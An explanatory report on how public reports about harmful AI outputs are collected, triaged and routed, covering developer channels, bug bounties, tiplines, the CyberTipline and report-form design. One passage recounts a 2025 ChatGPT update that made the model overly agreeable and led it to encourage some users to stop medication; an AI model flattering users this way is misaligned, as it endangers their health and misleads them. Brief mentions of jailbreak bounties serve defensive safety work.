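# Intake and triage of public reports about harmful AI outputs

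## What a reporting pipeline does and which channels exist for AI

When an AI system gives dangerous advice, produces an abusive image or does some other harm, the first person to see it is often a member of the public. A reporting channel lets that person tell someone who can act. AI developers, charities, research groups and some governments run such channels. A report is one submission by one person or organisation about one suspected harmful output or behaviour. The reporter is whoever sends it, whether a user, a victim, a bystander, a researcher or another company. The pipeline is everything that happens from when someone notices a problem to when they hear back.

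Child-protection hotlines have worked this way since the 1990s, and software companies have long paid outsiders to find bugs. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve AI reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and judged that AI is decades behind software in reporting.

### One report, from start to finish

A mother in Lucknow might ask a chatbot, in Hindi, how much of a common medicine to give her four-year-old for a fever, and the chatbot might answer with an adult dose. What has to happen before anyone fixes this?

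She has to notice that the answer is wrong. This is hard because she lacks the knowledge to spot the error, which is why she asked. Suppose a pharmacist corrects her.

Someone who wants to report a harmful output has to find a channel. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined the feedback tools of 32 products and found that they were often hard to find and unclearly worded. Even among the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted, many did not know what reporting options existed.

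Intake covers everything up to the moment an organisation stores the report: the channel, the questions on the form, the reporter's consent and the first checks. According to Longpre and colleagues, a developer needs to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model (for example, through a website or inside another company's product) to fix a problem. The mother probably knows the name of the app but may not know the rest. A report is actionable if it gives its recipient enough information to do something about it, and hers may not, through no fault of her own.

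Triage means deciding whether to reject a stored report, merge it with earlier ones about the same problem, answer it automatically, review it soon or review it immediately. For this report, a person or program must understand enough Hindi to see that it concerns a child and a drug. A reviewer who reads Hindi may still know nothing about children's doses, in which case the report needs escalation, which means passing it to a specialist (here a pharmacist or a doctor) or to an outside authority.

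Routing sends the report to whoever can act on it. Only the developer can change the model, so a charity that receives the mother's report has to pass it on. Other developers also have reason to look at the report, since their models may make the same mistake. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Finally, someone should reply to the person who made the report. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of this stage by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Using an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, researchers reported 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders through OpenAI's web form. Two weeks later they had received one reply, which did not identify the report it was answering. The test covered only one account over two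 weeks, more than a year ago, and the lack of replies does not prove that nobody read the other 19 reports, but a reporter who gets no reply cannot tell whether anyone did.

### Three things people report

The wrong dose could enter a pipeline in three forms, and they need different evidence and different recipients.

The mother is reporting a harmful answer from a private conversation. Nobody else has seen the answer, and only the developer can investigate the model that produced it, so the developer is the natural recipient of her report.

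Now suppose someone uses AI to make a video in which a famous doctor recommends the same dose, and the video spreads through family WhatsApp groups. Reports about this video concern AI-made material that circulates in public. The people who send them usually cannot tell which model made the video, but that hardly matters for the urgent work, which is to tell viewers that the advice is false and remove the copies that platforms can see. Fact-checkers and platforms are better placed to do this than the developer.

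Finally, suppose a researcher asks the chatbot the mother's question a hundred times in Hindi and a hundred times in English. Thirty of the Hindi answers give the adult dose, and none of the English ones do. The researcher has found a reproducible flaw and can give the developer a test to run before and after fixing it.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The chatbot's tendency to give adult doses in Hindi is a flaw from the day the developer releases the model, even if nobody ever asks for a dose. If a child swallows the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. Safety engineers use "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident,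 while security professionals call them "vulnerabilities".

The distinction matters because many channels accept only one or the other. The mother's case fits poorly in a channel that accepts only reports of harm that has already happened, because the pharmacist stepped in.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

In ChatGPT, the mother would tap the thumbs-down under the answer, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. OpenAI also has a web form and separate report options for shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT that users build). Someone who opens a shared conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Automated systems and a trained team review the reports, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our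 services for individuals*.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, has a "Bad response" button. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* lists "Offensive / Unsafe" among the reasons a user can select, and a separate menu item handles legal complaints. The user must be signed in. The feedback includes the conversation, trained staff review it, and Google may keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. People with school accounts can press the button but cannot add a comment to explain what was wrong.

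Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on email. Its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people to write in about safety issues "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". People can also use a web form to report content that breaks Anthropic's usage policies or local law, and shared conversations have a report button. A separate form covers universal jailbreaks (techniques that consistently get past a model's safeguards) in the area of biological threats. In July 2026 Anthropic directed emails about safety issues and jailbreaks to its user-safety address, but two months earlier its bug bounty rules had directed much the same concerns to a different address.

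A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but most bounties turn away findings like those of the researcher with the two hundred test questions. Anthropic limits its public programme to infrastructure and code and puts harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. Google also excludes content problems from its AI programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's explanation: "We don't believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format." The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March comes closest to accepting such findings. It covers flaws such as attacks that hijack an AI agent, and it will consider others case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have discrete remedies. A dosing error in one language plainly opens a direct path to harm, but it is unclear whether it has a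 discrete remedy.

Google sends content complaints to the button because in-product feedback captures the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need for diagnosis (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). That is a good argument in the mother's case, since she could not supply those details herself. It is weaker in the researcher's case, because the evidence is a pattern across two hundred conversations and a button attached to one answer has no obvious place for it.

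OpenAI also provides a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The form may not suit a report of a wrong dose, which is dangerous but not obviously illegal. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026, which brings heavier duties from January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

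### Channels outside the developers

People can also report to incident databases, which collect and publish cases about any AI system. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, most entries in these databases are news events. The databases therefore include a death followed by a lawsuit but probably miss a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time.

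Support groups receive a different kind of report. The Human Line Project, a group run by people with lived experience, put a form on its website for reporting mental health harm linked to chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026, some of them by relatives, partners and friends. An in-product reporting button works poorly for these people because the conversation is in someone else's account. The reports can't be used to estimate how common such harm is because the people who submitted them were self-selected.

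Governments also take some reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts reports of security incidents involving any system, and California has a public portal for reporting serious AI incidents. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes suspect audio and video through a WhatsApp number.

Researchers have the opposite problem of too many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. Their system, FLARE-AI, is meant to let researchers report to all of them with one submission, but when it launched in July 2026 only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Many researchers skip the forms and post their findings on social media.

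### The nearest evidence: tiplines, flags and the CyberTipline

Public evidence on how well the AI channels work is thin. Three older systems are much better documented, and all of them face the same basic task of finding the reports that need action in a large and uneven flow from outsiders.

A fact-checking tipline is a number or account, often on WhatsApp, to which people forward suspect material to get an answer about it. Fact-checkers need tiplines on WhatsApp because it encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipients can read them. Neither the company nor a fact-checker can look for false claims in messages unless somebody forwards them. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* studied a tipline from India's 2019 general election and found that it also received 67% of the images and 23% of the text messages that people shared more than 100 times in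 public WhatsApp groups.

A platform's flagging system, such as the report button on a social network, lets users mark a post so that the platform can decide whether it breaks the rules or the law. Unlike a tipline, a flagging system is run by the company that hosts the material. Europe's Digital Services Act requires reporting mechanisms to be user-friendly, but *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes the interfaces as often opaque and out of step with what users expect.

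The CyberTipline is the US clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, has run it since 1998, and US law requires companies to report cases they become aware of. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Staff label images of abuse, and software recognises known files when they arrive again. NCMEC makes the reports available to the police, and in 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

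AI companies already submit reports to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026. However, a large number of reports is of little use if they lack actionable information. Of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and concerned suspected abuse material in training data. NCMEC found no actionable information in them about offenders or victims.

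### Where the comparison weakens

Tiplines do well with popular material because many people see it. If one recipient ignores a viral image, another will forward it. But only the mother saw the answer she got, and if she says nothing, there is no report. The flaw behind that answer is more like the viral image, because it may produce bad doses for thousands of parents in slightly different words. Dai and colleagues base their proposal on the idea that one bad experience need not mean a problem with the system, but an accumulation of similar ones may. The pipeline then has to recognise that differently worded answers share a flaw, which is harder than recognising a copied file.

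Another weakness of the CyberTipline comparison is that members of the public sent only about 170,000 of its 21.3 million reports, less than 1%. Companies sent the rest, so its record is better evidence about sorting company reports than about helping worried parents.

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on a second try, whereas a forwarded video is unchanged when a fact-checker opens it. Suppose the chatbot gives a parent the adult dose instead of the child's one time in ten. A reviewer who asks three times has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing nothing wrong and closing the report. The reviewer would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. To pay a bounty for an attack that hijacks an agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time. That threshold may be sensible for deciding whom to pay, but using it to judge danger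 would mean dismissing reports about a chatbot that gives one parent in ten the wrong dose.

Platforms and hotlines can often resolve a case by having content taken down, and NCMEC reports that images and videos are removed an average of 2.6 days after it sends a notice. But the mother's answer is in her own chat history, and deleting it would protect nobody. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* gives examples of what the company may do about content that breaks its rules: restrict accounts, warn users, limit sharing, block search results, hide GPTs and remove forum posts. These measures all act on a user or on published material, so none would correct the dose given to the next parent who asks.

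To fix the cause of a harmful output, the developer has to change the model or the product around it. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe Google's remedy as "long-term, model-wide safety training". Sometimes the change is quick. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week, as Dai and colleagues recount. The complaints spread partly because thousands of people had run into the same fault and the screenshots were funny, which wouldn't be true of a dosing error that occurs only in Hindi.

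The same episode exposed a risk that a hotline does not face. Frik and colleagues note that OpenAI named, among the causes, an extra training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The button the mother would use to send her warning also records whether people liked an answer, and in this case those ratings had helped make the model worse.

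## Getting people to report, and to report well

Most people who see something harmful online do not report it. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed internet users aged 13 to 24 in 2022, 67% had recently come across potentially harmful content, but only 17% said they reported it. The survey asked about online content in general, not about chatbots.

The mother in Lucknow has less reason to report than most people. Once the pharmacist has corrected the dose, she has what she needs, and a report would mainly help parents she will never meet. By contrast, someone who forwards a rumour to a tipline hopes to find out whether it is true. An AI reporting channel could use that motive by inviting people to send in answers they are unsure about. The mother could then send in the wrong dose before her child swallowed it, but somebody would also have to check a great many correct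 answers.

### What reporters want

People with an abusive image online usually want it removed. Take It Down, which NCMEC runs alongside the CyberTipline, is for people who think explicit images of them from before they turned 18 may be circulating. It turns each image into a hash, a short code that identifies the file, which participating platforms can use to find and remove copies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests, according to NCMEC, while the CyberTipline received just over 5,700 reports directly from victims. The two services handle different cases, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with victims coming forward more readily when they can expect a removal than when they are starting an investigation.

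Those 5,700 reports were more than double the 2024 figure. This could mean that more children were harmed, that more of them were willing to come forward, or both. Victims still sent only about 3% of the 170,193 reports from the public.

Companies send more than 99% of all CyberTipline reports, largely because the law requires them to. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, extended that requirement to online enticement and child sex trafficking. In 2025 enticement reports rose by 158% and trafficking reports by 323%, and NCMEC credits the law for much of the increase. No other incentive in this section has increased reporting as much.

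However, the duty to report does not require companies to report well. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC now publishes the names of twelve companies for which more than half of reports had this problem. The list includes several AI businesses, such as xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. In early 2026 NCMEC saw significant improvement from three of the twelve, including xAI. Publicity may have helped, though NCMEC also contacts such companies privately.

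Researchers who look for flaws on purpose have other motives. Some want money. Many want credit, and bug bounties usually offer to name the finder. Others just want the flaw fixed, and they are the most likely to give up on a company that never answers.

### What stops them

Effort is the most obvious deterrent to reporting, and the hidden buttons and long forms that Frik and Longpre and their colleagues describe add to it. Shame also deters people, but it is harder for developers to see. A user who reports a chatbot's answer normally hands over the conversation around it. Somebody who asked about a sexual problem, an abortion or a wish to die may leave a dangerous answer unreported rather than let a stranger read the question.

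Fear of punishment affects researchers most. To show that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, a researcher has to get it to do so, which may break the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reports that many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from probing their models, and proposes protecting researchers who act in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. Ordinary users may have a milder form of this fear, since anyone who reports an alarming answer may have to explain why they asked the question.

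Another barrier to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen. Researchers quoted by Stanford HAI complain that people either email flaws to developers, "never to be seen again", or shame the company on social media. In CCDH's test, the teenager's account got one reply to 20 reports, which would have given its owner good reason to believe the same.

### Checkpoint's promise

A channel can create that belief by promising too much. In April 2019, shortly before India's general election, WhatsApp announced a tipline called Checkpoint, run by the Indian startup Proto. According to the press release, users could forward a rumour and a "verification center" would tell them whether it was true, false, misleading, disputed or out of scope. Reuters and the Washington Post presented it as a tip line against fake news.

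But Proto wrote in the project's FAQ that the main purpose was to gather research data, and that Checkpoint was "not a helpline that will be able to provide a response to every user", the journalism institute Poynter reported. According to the FAQ, a reply might take up to 24 hours, but a Wall Street Journal reporter who had sent several messages was still waiting after more than 30. Jency Jacob, the managing editor of the fact-checking site Boom Live, told Poynter, "They really messed this up." He had understood from a presentation that Checkpoint would pass queries on to fact-checkers.

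People used the tipline anyway, sending 157,995 messages in four months, but many of them were waiting for an answer. For *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, a journalist went through the larger groups of similar messages. In these groups, more distinct messages were about the tipline itself (2,957) than contained a claim that someone could check (2,536). In the messages about the tipline, people followed up on earlier submissions, asked what the service was, or asked for fact checks in other languages.

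That study advised academics to work with fact-checking organisations, and its researchers knew of no successful tipline run solely as a research project. Few people may have tried, so this doesn't show that such a tipline must fail. Still, a university group that wants to collect harmful chatbot answers would be in much the same position as Proto. If it can't answer everyone, it should say so in its advertisements and first automatic message, because hardly anybody reads an FAQ before forwarding something.

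### Maldita's chatbot

Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, answered requests through a WhatsApp tipline, and for a while it could not keep up. "We were failing our community," its co-founder Clara Jiménez Cruz told Poynter. One staff member handled 200 to 300 requests a day. During the pandemic the daily average rose to 950, and some people waited weeks for a reply.

In July 2020 Maldita added a chatbot that compares the wording of forwarded messages with the organisation's published fact checks and, if it finds a match, replies with the article. Staff can step into the chat if the bot picks the wrong article or the user asks for a person. The system also stores what people send in a searchable database, which helps Maldita see what is spreading. Proto wanted that kind of data too, but Maldita gave people help in return.

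Jiménez Cruz gives at least as much credit to the community as to the software. Maldita treats its audience as allies who pass on suspicious messages for everyone's benefit, and she thinks people do this only for an organisation they trust. She is describing her own organisation, and nobody compared the tipline with and without the bot. Still, her account is plausible, because quick answers build trust and that trust encourages people to send more messages.

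A channel for AI reports could copy the bot when a report matches a known flaw. If ten parents have reported that a chatbot gives wrong medicine doses in Hindi, the eleventh could immediately receive a warning not to rely on it for medicines, with a link to proper dosing advice. The first parent is harder to help because there is no earlier report to match. Jacob had raised the same objection to Checkpoint, asking what would happen to new claims that take time to check. When a flaw is new, the channel can only confirm at first that the report has arrived and say when the reporter might hear more.

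### Acknowledgements and status updates

Some software projects answer reports with very few people. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, reply to each security report to confirm that a human has seen it. If they reject a report, they explain why, according to curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In the terms of its public bug bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days. The same terms give an email address for reporting harmful outputs, but no deadline for a reply.

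EU law requires some of these courtesies. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must confirm that it has received a notice of illegal content, provided the sender left contact details. It must then tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. It must do both "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline. These rules do not guarantee that reporting is easy. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the rules on notices, partly because they put unnecessary steps in the way of people trying to flag illegal content.

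### Anonymity and legal protection

Anonymity deals with shame and some of the fear of punishment. It also makes follow-up harder, since a reviewer can't ask an anonymous reporter which version of the app they used. A channel can reduce this problem by giving each reporter a case number they can use to check for questions and updates. Under the Digital Services Act, a standard notice includes the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse, where asking for a name could deter people most.

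Researchers who want credit or payment have to give their names, so they need a promise about what the company will do with that information. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can adopt instead of drafting their own (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026).

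How much protection a researcher gets depends on the programme's terms. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research under its public bounty, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Researchers may not tell anyone else about a vulnerability until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can, though they can report similar problems to other companies. The promise does not mention account bans. Because the programme excludes harmful outputs, it is unclear whether someone who tests the model for wrong doses and emails the results has any protection.

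### Trusted flaggers

Organisations that report often may care more about having their reports handled first than about getting a reply to each one. A trusted flagger is an organisation whose reports a platform handles first because of the organisation's record. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, national regulators grant this status to bodies that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. Platforms must give priority to notices from these bodies, but they still decide whether to remove anything.

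Trusted flagger status rewards good reports as well as frequent ones. Trusted flaggers must publish a yearly account of their notices. If one sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, a platform can complain to the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the status. An individual has much less to lose by sending a careless report.

These duties apply to illegal content on online platforms, and the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so they may not cover a chatbot's answers. A developer could still set up a similar scheme voluntarily. An Indian poison-control centre, for example, would hear about many dosing errors, could check each one before reporting it, and would be easy to contact with follow-up questions. The drawback is that prioritising reports from such organisations would delay the handling of harms that no organisation reports.

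### What AI developers pay for

Bounties are the most direct incentive to report, and developers limit them to a narrow range of findings. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for three main kinds: ways to make its AI agents do harm, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek, the maximum is $7,500, for a serious problem that the researcher can reproduce consistently and submits with clear suggestions for fixing it. OpenAI makes the final decision on every payment.

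The larger rewards are for breaking specific safeguards, in programmes that choose their participants. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in an earlier programme for universal jailbreaks on an unreleased system, and has since opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Google pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for attacks such as changing a victim's account or data, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

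Developers have some reason to be this selective. A reviewer can test in minutes whether a prompt gets past a safeguard, but a report that "the model gave bad advice" could describe millions of conversations. Still, developers end up paying the most for problems that skilled attackers can find, which are not necessarily the ones already hurting people.

### False flags

If reports can get content removed, people will also use them to target those they dislike. A group that dislikes a journalist can agree to report all of the journalist's posts, hoping that an automated system or a hurried reviewer takes them down. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number and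 share of the person's notices that were manifestly unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

This works against one persistent abuser but less well against a thousand accounts that each send one false notice, because no single account does so frequently. To catch such a campaign, a platform has to look at the pattern across accounts.

People have less to gain from reporting a private chatbot answer in bad faith, since the report doesn't silence anybody. The risk is greater for shared conversations and custom GPTs, because a rival can try to have them taken down. An organised group could also try to steer a model through its ratings if the developer uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training, as OpenAI did before its over-agreeable update of April 2025.

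Open channels also attract plenty of irrelevant messages and calls. Indian fact-checkers told Meedan, a non-profit that makes tipline software, that they received job enquiries, requests to arrange meetings with celebrities, pornography and video calls at all hours. Some had shut their helplines. A short menu and a limit on messages per user would screen out part of this, but would require a little more effort from everyone else.

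### The flood at curl

The curl project shows how paying for reports can attract bad ones when reports take almost no effort to write. Its bounty paid roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which 73, or about 15%, were real vulnerabilities, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. AI-written reports then began to arrive in large numbers. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the 2025 reports were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

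If a report that a chatbot wrote in a minute has one chance in a hundred of winning $500, the sender can expect $5 for that minute. If each report takes a volunteer an hour to disprove, the project spends about a hundred hours to learn of one minor flaw. Higher pay for serious flaws also encourages exaggeration, and Stenberg calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

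He tried less drastic remedies first. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. LWN reports that public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, and from March it took them through HackerOne without rewards.

By April the junk had almost disappeared. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. AI tools for finding flaws had improved at about the same time, and maintainers of many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, so ending the rewards may not explain the improvement. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling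 changed". Still, the volume doubled after the rewards ended, which shows that plenty of people will report without being paid.

Good reports can also overwhelm a team. The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to post minor and medium flaws in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, and says he sees no way around it.

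Turning reports away can also delay serious ones. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, reported one of the worst vulnerabilities curl had seen in a long time. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the problem. The team confirmed it within hours, and curl brought its next release forward by two weeks. If Tong had sent the same report on 1 July, it would have waited more than a month.

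Stenberg's advice to reporters explains much of that speed. He asks them to open with a human-written paragraph that describes the problem and its harm in a few sentences, and then to include a script that triggers the problem. If the reporter leaves out the script, the maintainers have to write one. GitHub similarly welcomes reports prepared with AI as long as the sender has reproduced the flaw and can show its effect. The researcher with two hundred test questions could easily meet such a standard, but a channel that required it would lose the mother's report because she could not meet it.

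### What the bounty platforms changed

Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, found in March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Some of the senders were beginners who passed on whatever an AI agent told them, and some were automated systems sending reports in bulk. Security firms also appeared to be sending thin reports from many accounts to learn which ones Bugcrowd accepted and to train their own AI systems on the verdicts. The clear verdicts these firms seemed to be after are also one of the best things a channel can offer honest reporters.

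Bugcrowd banned accounts that farmed verdicts in this way and began suspending some that sent ten invalid reports in a row. In May it also began requiring everyone who submits to its managed paid programmes to prove their identity, the company announced. Researchers have to take a live selfie and upload a government ID, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*. Accounts with poor records can have only a limited number of reports open at once.

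HackerOne introduced identity checks for bounties between July and September. It also uses AI agents to close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates, and these agents now process nearly half of all reports, according to Lee (2026) in *Navigating the AI Wave*. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews it. This gives honest reporters an easy way to object, but a determined spammer can use it too.

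Others stopped accepting reports or restricted who could send them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026 because AI was changing the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Node.js, a widely used programming tool, began to require a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. At first newcomers could still send a few reports, but since 19 February 2026 they have had to contact the team through a chat workspace instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

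A rule like that suits a project whose best reports come from regulars. Most people who meet a harmful chatbot answer will report once in their lives, if at all, and will never build up a score. Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer a better model, because both require identity checks for paid programmes but not for unpaid ones. An AI developer could likewise require a passport from the researcher seeking a $7,500 payment but not from the mother.

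## Designing the report form

Each extra question on a report form gives the reviewer more information but makes some people abandon the form. Suppose a thousand people open a form and 3% of those remaining give up at each question. A form with seven questions would bring in about 810 reports, and one with 53 questions about 200. The 3% is an illustration, and the real loss depends on what the form asks. Most people can say what happened, but they may give up when asked which version of the model they used.

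The people who give up on the form also differ from those who finish it. If mostly researchers finish, the organisation may wrongly conclude that researchers run into most of the problems.

### Twelve forms compared

In Longpre and colleagues' survey of twelve reporting systems, OpenAI's bug bounty form was the shortest, with seven fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, was the longest, with 53. The number of compulsory fields ranged from four on OpenAI's form to as many as 20 on CISA's.

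A longer form does not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's form for reporting content, which is meant for general users, has 12 to 15 fields and covers eight of the kinds of information the survey looked for. Its bounty form has seven fields and covers eleven. OpenAI also requires general users to fill in more compulsory fields than professional bug hunters.

Only three of the twelve systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with security flaws. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material. Recipients of reports told the researchers they urgently need to know whether a reporter has published a flaw or is about to, but only CERT and Google ask. The researchers looked at most of the forms in the second half of 2025, so some may have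 changed since.

### FLARE-AI's form

FLARE-AI, a system built by the same researchers, starts with three yes/no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve CSAM, real or synthetic? The first two answers determine which of four types of report the person fills in: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The mother's report would presumably be a hazard, since nobody was hurt and nobody attacked anything. If the third answer is yes, the system stops the report and shows the person where to go instead.

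After that, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Someone who reports an accidental error, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Six fields are compulsory: who is reporting, which system, what kind of flaw, what happened, when it happened and what effects it had. Reporters who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields. Contact details are optional.

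Some of the form's best features came from people who tried early versions. Security researchers asked for an "unknown" option so that people who don't know the model wouldn't have to guess. The label "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" because choosing the original seemed like admitting wrongdoing. Reporters now answer two questions about severity, one for the individual and one for society, because a chatbot that flatters millions of users may do little harm to each of them but a lot to society.

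The question about bad intent suits researchers better than the public. The mother doesn't know whether someone could exploit a wrong dose, so her answer would be of little use to a reviewer. A form for the public could leave that question to staff.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mainly in North America and Europe. They were academics, developers' staff, security specialists and others with a professional interest, and the list includes no group of ordinary users. The researchers say that fewer people give up when the form shows only relevant questions, but they give no measurements of this. Requiring six fields is a sensible guess, because no one has yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up triage, which the researchers leave to future work.

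They also accept that some recipients will need more information than a single form can reasonably collect. If the channel has a way to contact reporters, a reviewer can ask for the rest later, only in the few cases that need it, which spares most reporters the extra questions.

### What a developer needs to reproduce an answer

To reproduce the wrong dose, the developer needs much more information than most reporting systems ask for. Longpre and colleagues found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A button inside the product can supply most of the information the developer needs.

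| Detail | Why it matters | Can a button capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Another version may answer correctly | Yes |
| Product | The model may behave differently on the developer's website and inside another company's app | Yes, if the developer runs the product |
| Settings | A longer thinking mode, web search, saved memories or custom instructions can change the answer | Yes |
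| Location and language | Laws differ between countries, and a flaw may appear in only one language | Roughly |
| Date and time | Staff can find the right entry in the logs | Yes |
| Full conversation | Earlier messages affect later answers | Yes, with permission |
| What was wrong | The answer may look fine to a reviewer | No |
| What happened afterwards | Somebody may have acted on the answer | No |

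A reviewer may need the full conversation to judge the chatbot's answer. If the mother said in her first message that her son was four and asked about the dose in her fifth, a screenshot of the last answer would not show that the chatbot had been told his age, and a reviewer might reasonably think it had assumed the patient was an adult.

The model version is the hardest detail for users to supply, since online products often don't display it and developers can change the model without users noticing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted something better than a box for typing a session number, such as an automatically generated link to the conversation. The developer's staff could then use the link to look up the version and settings in their records.

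Report buttons work less well when the model runs inside another company's product. If someone asked a question in a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy might know only that it had sent the question to a model. It would have to keep the developer's request number and pass it on with any report. An outside charity can't see these records, so its form should ask for a link to the conversation or explain how to copy the whole exchange.

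### Consent and privacy

A report button that collects the whole conversation may also collect the boy's name, his other illnesses and an unrelated question about his mother's health. EU data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it. The company may collect only what it needs for its stated purpose. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act gives people the option to read a consent request in English or any of 22 Indian languages, so an English-only notice would not be enough for the mother.

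Before someone submits a report, the form should show them exactly what will go to the developer, including details the form has added automatically. A parent, for example, should be able to hide her son's name without deleting the message that contains his age, because the reviewer needs the age. The form should also show who will read the report and how long the developer will keep it.

The form should ask separately for permission to investigate a conversation, to train a model on it, and to give it to another organisation. The report should go through even if the person refuses the last two. With a single "I agree" box, someone reporting a dangerous dose in an AI's answer would have to accept all three.

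FLARE-AI lets people create and download a report without storing it on a server. Its design also includes a scan for personal information in the text boxes and different levels of access, so that a developer can see technical details that are left out of a public database. A scan will miss some personal information, particularly in languages its makers did not test, so the reporter should still get a preview of the report.

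### One box for "Generative AI"

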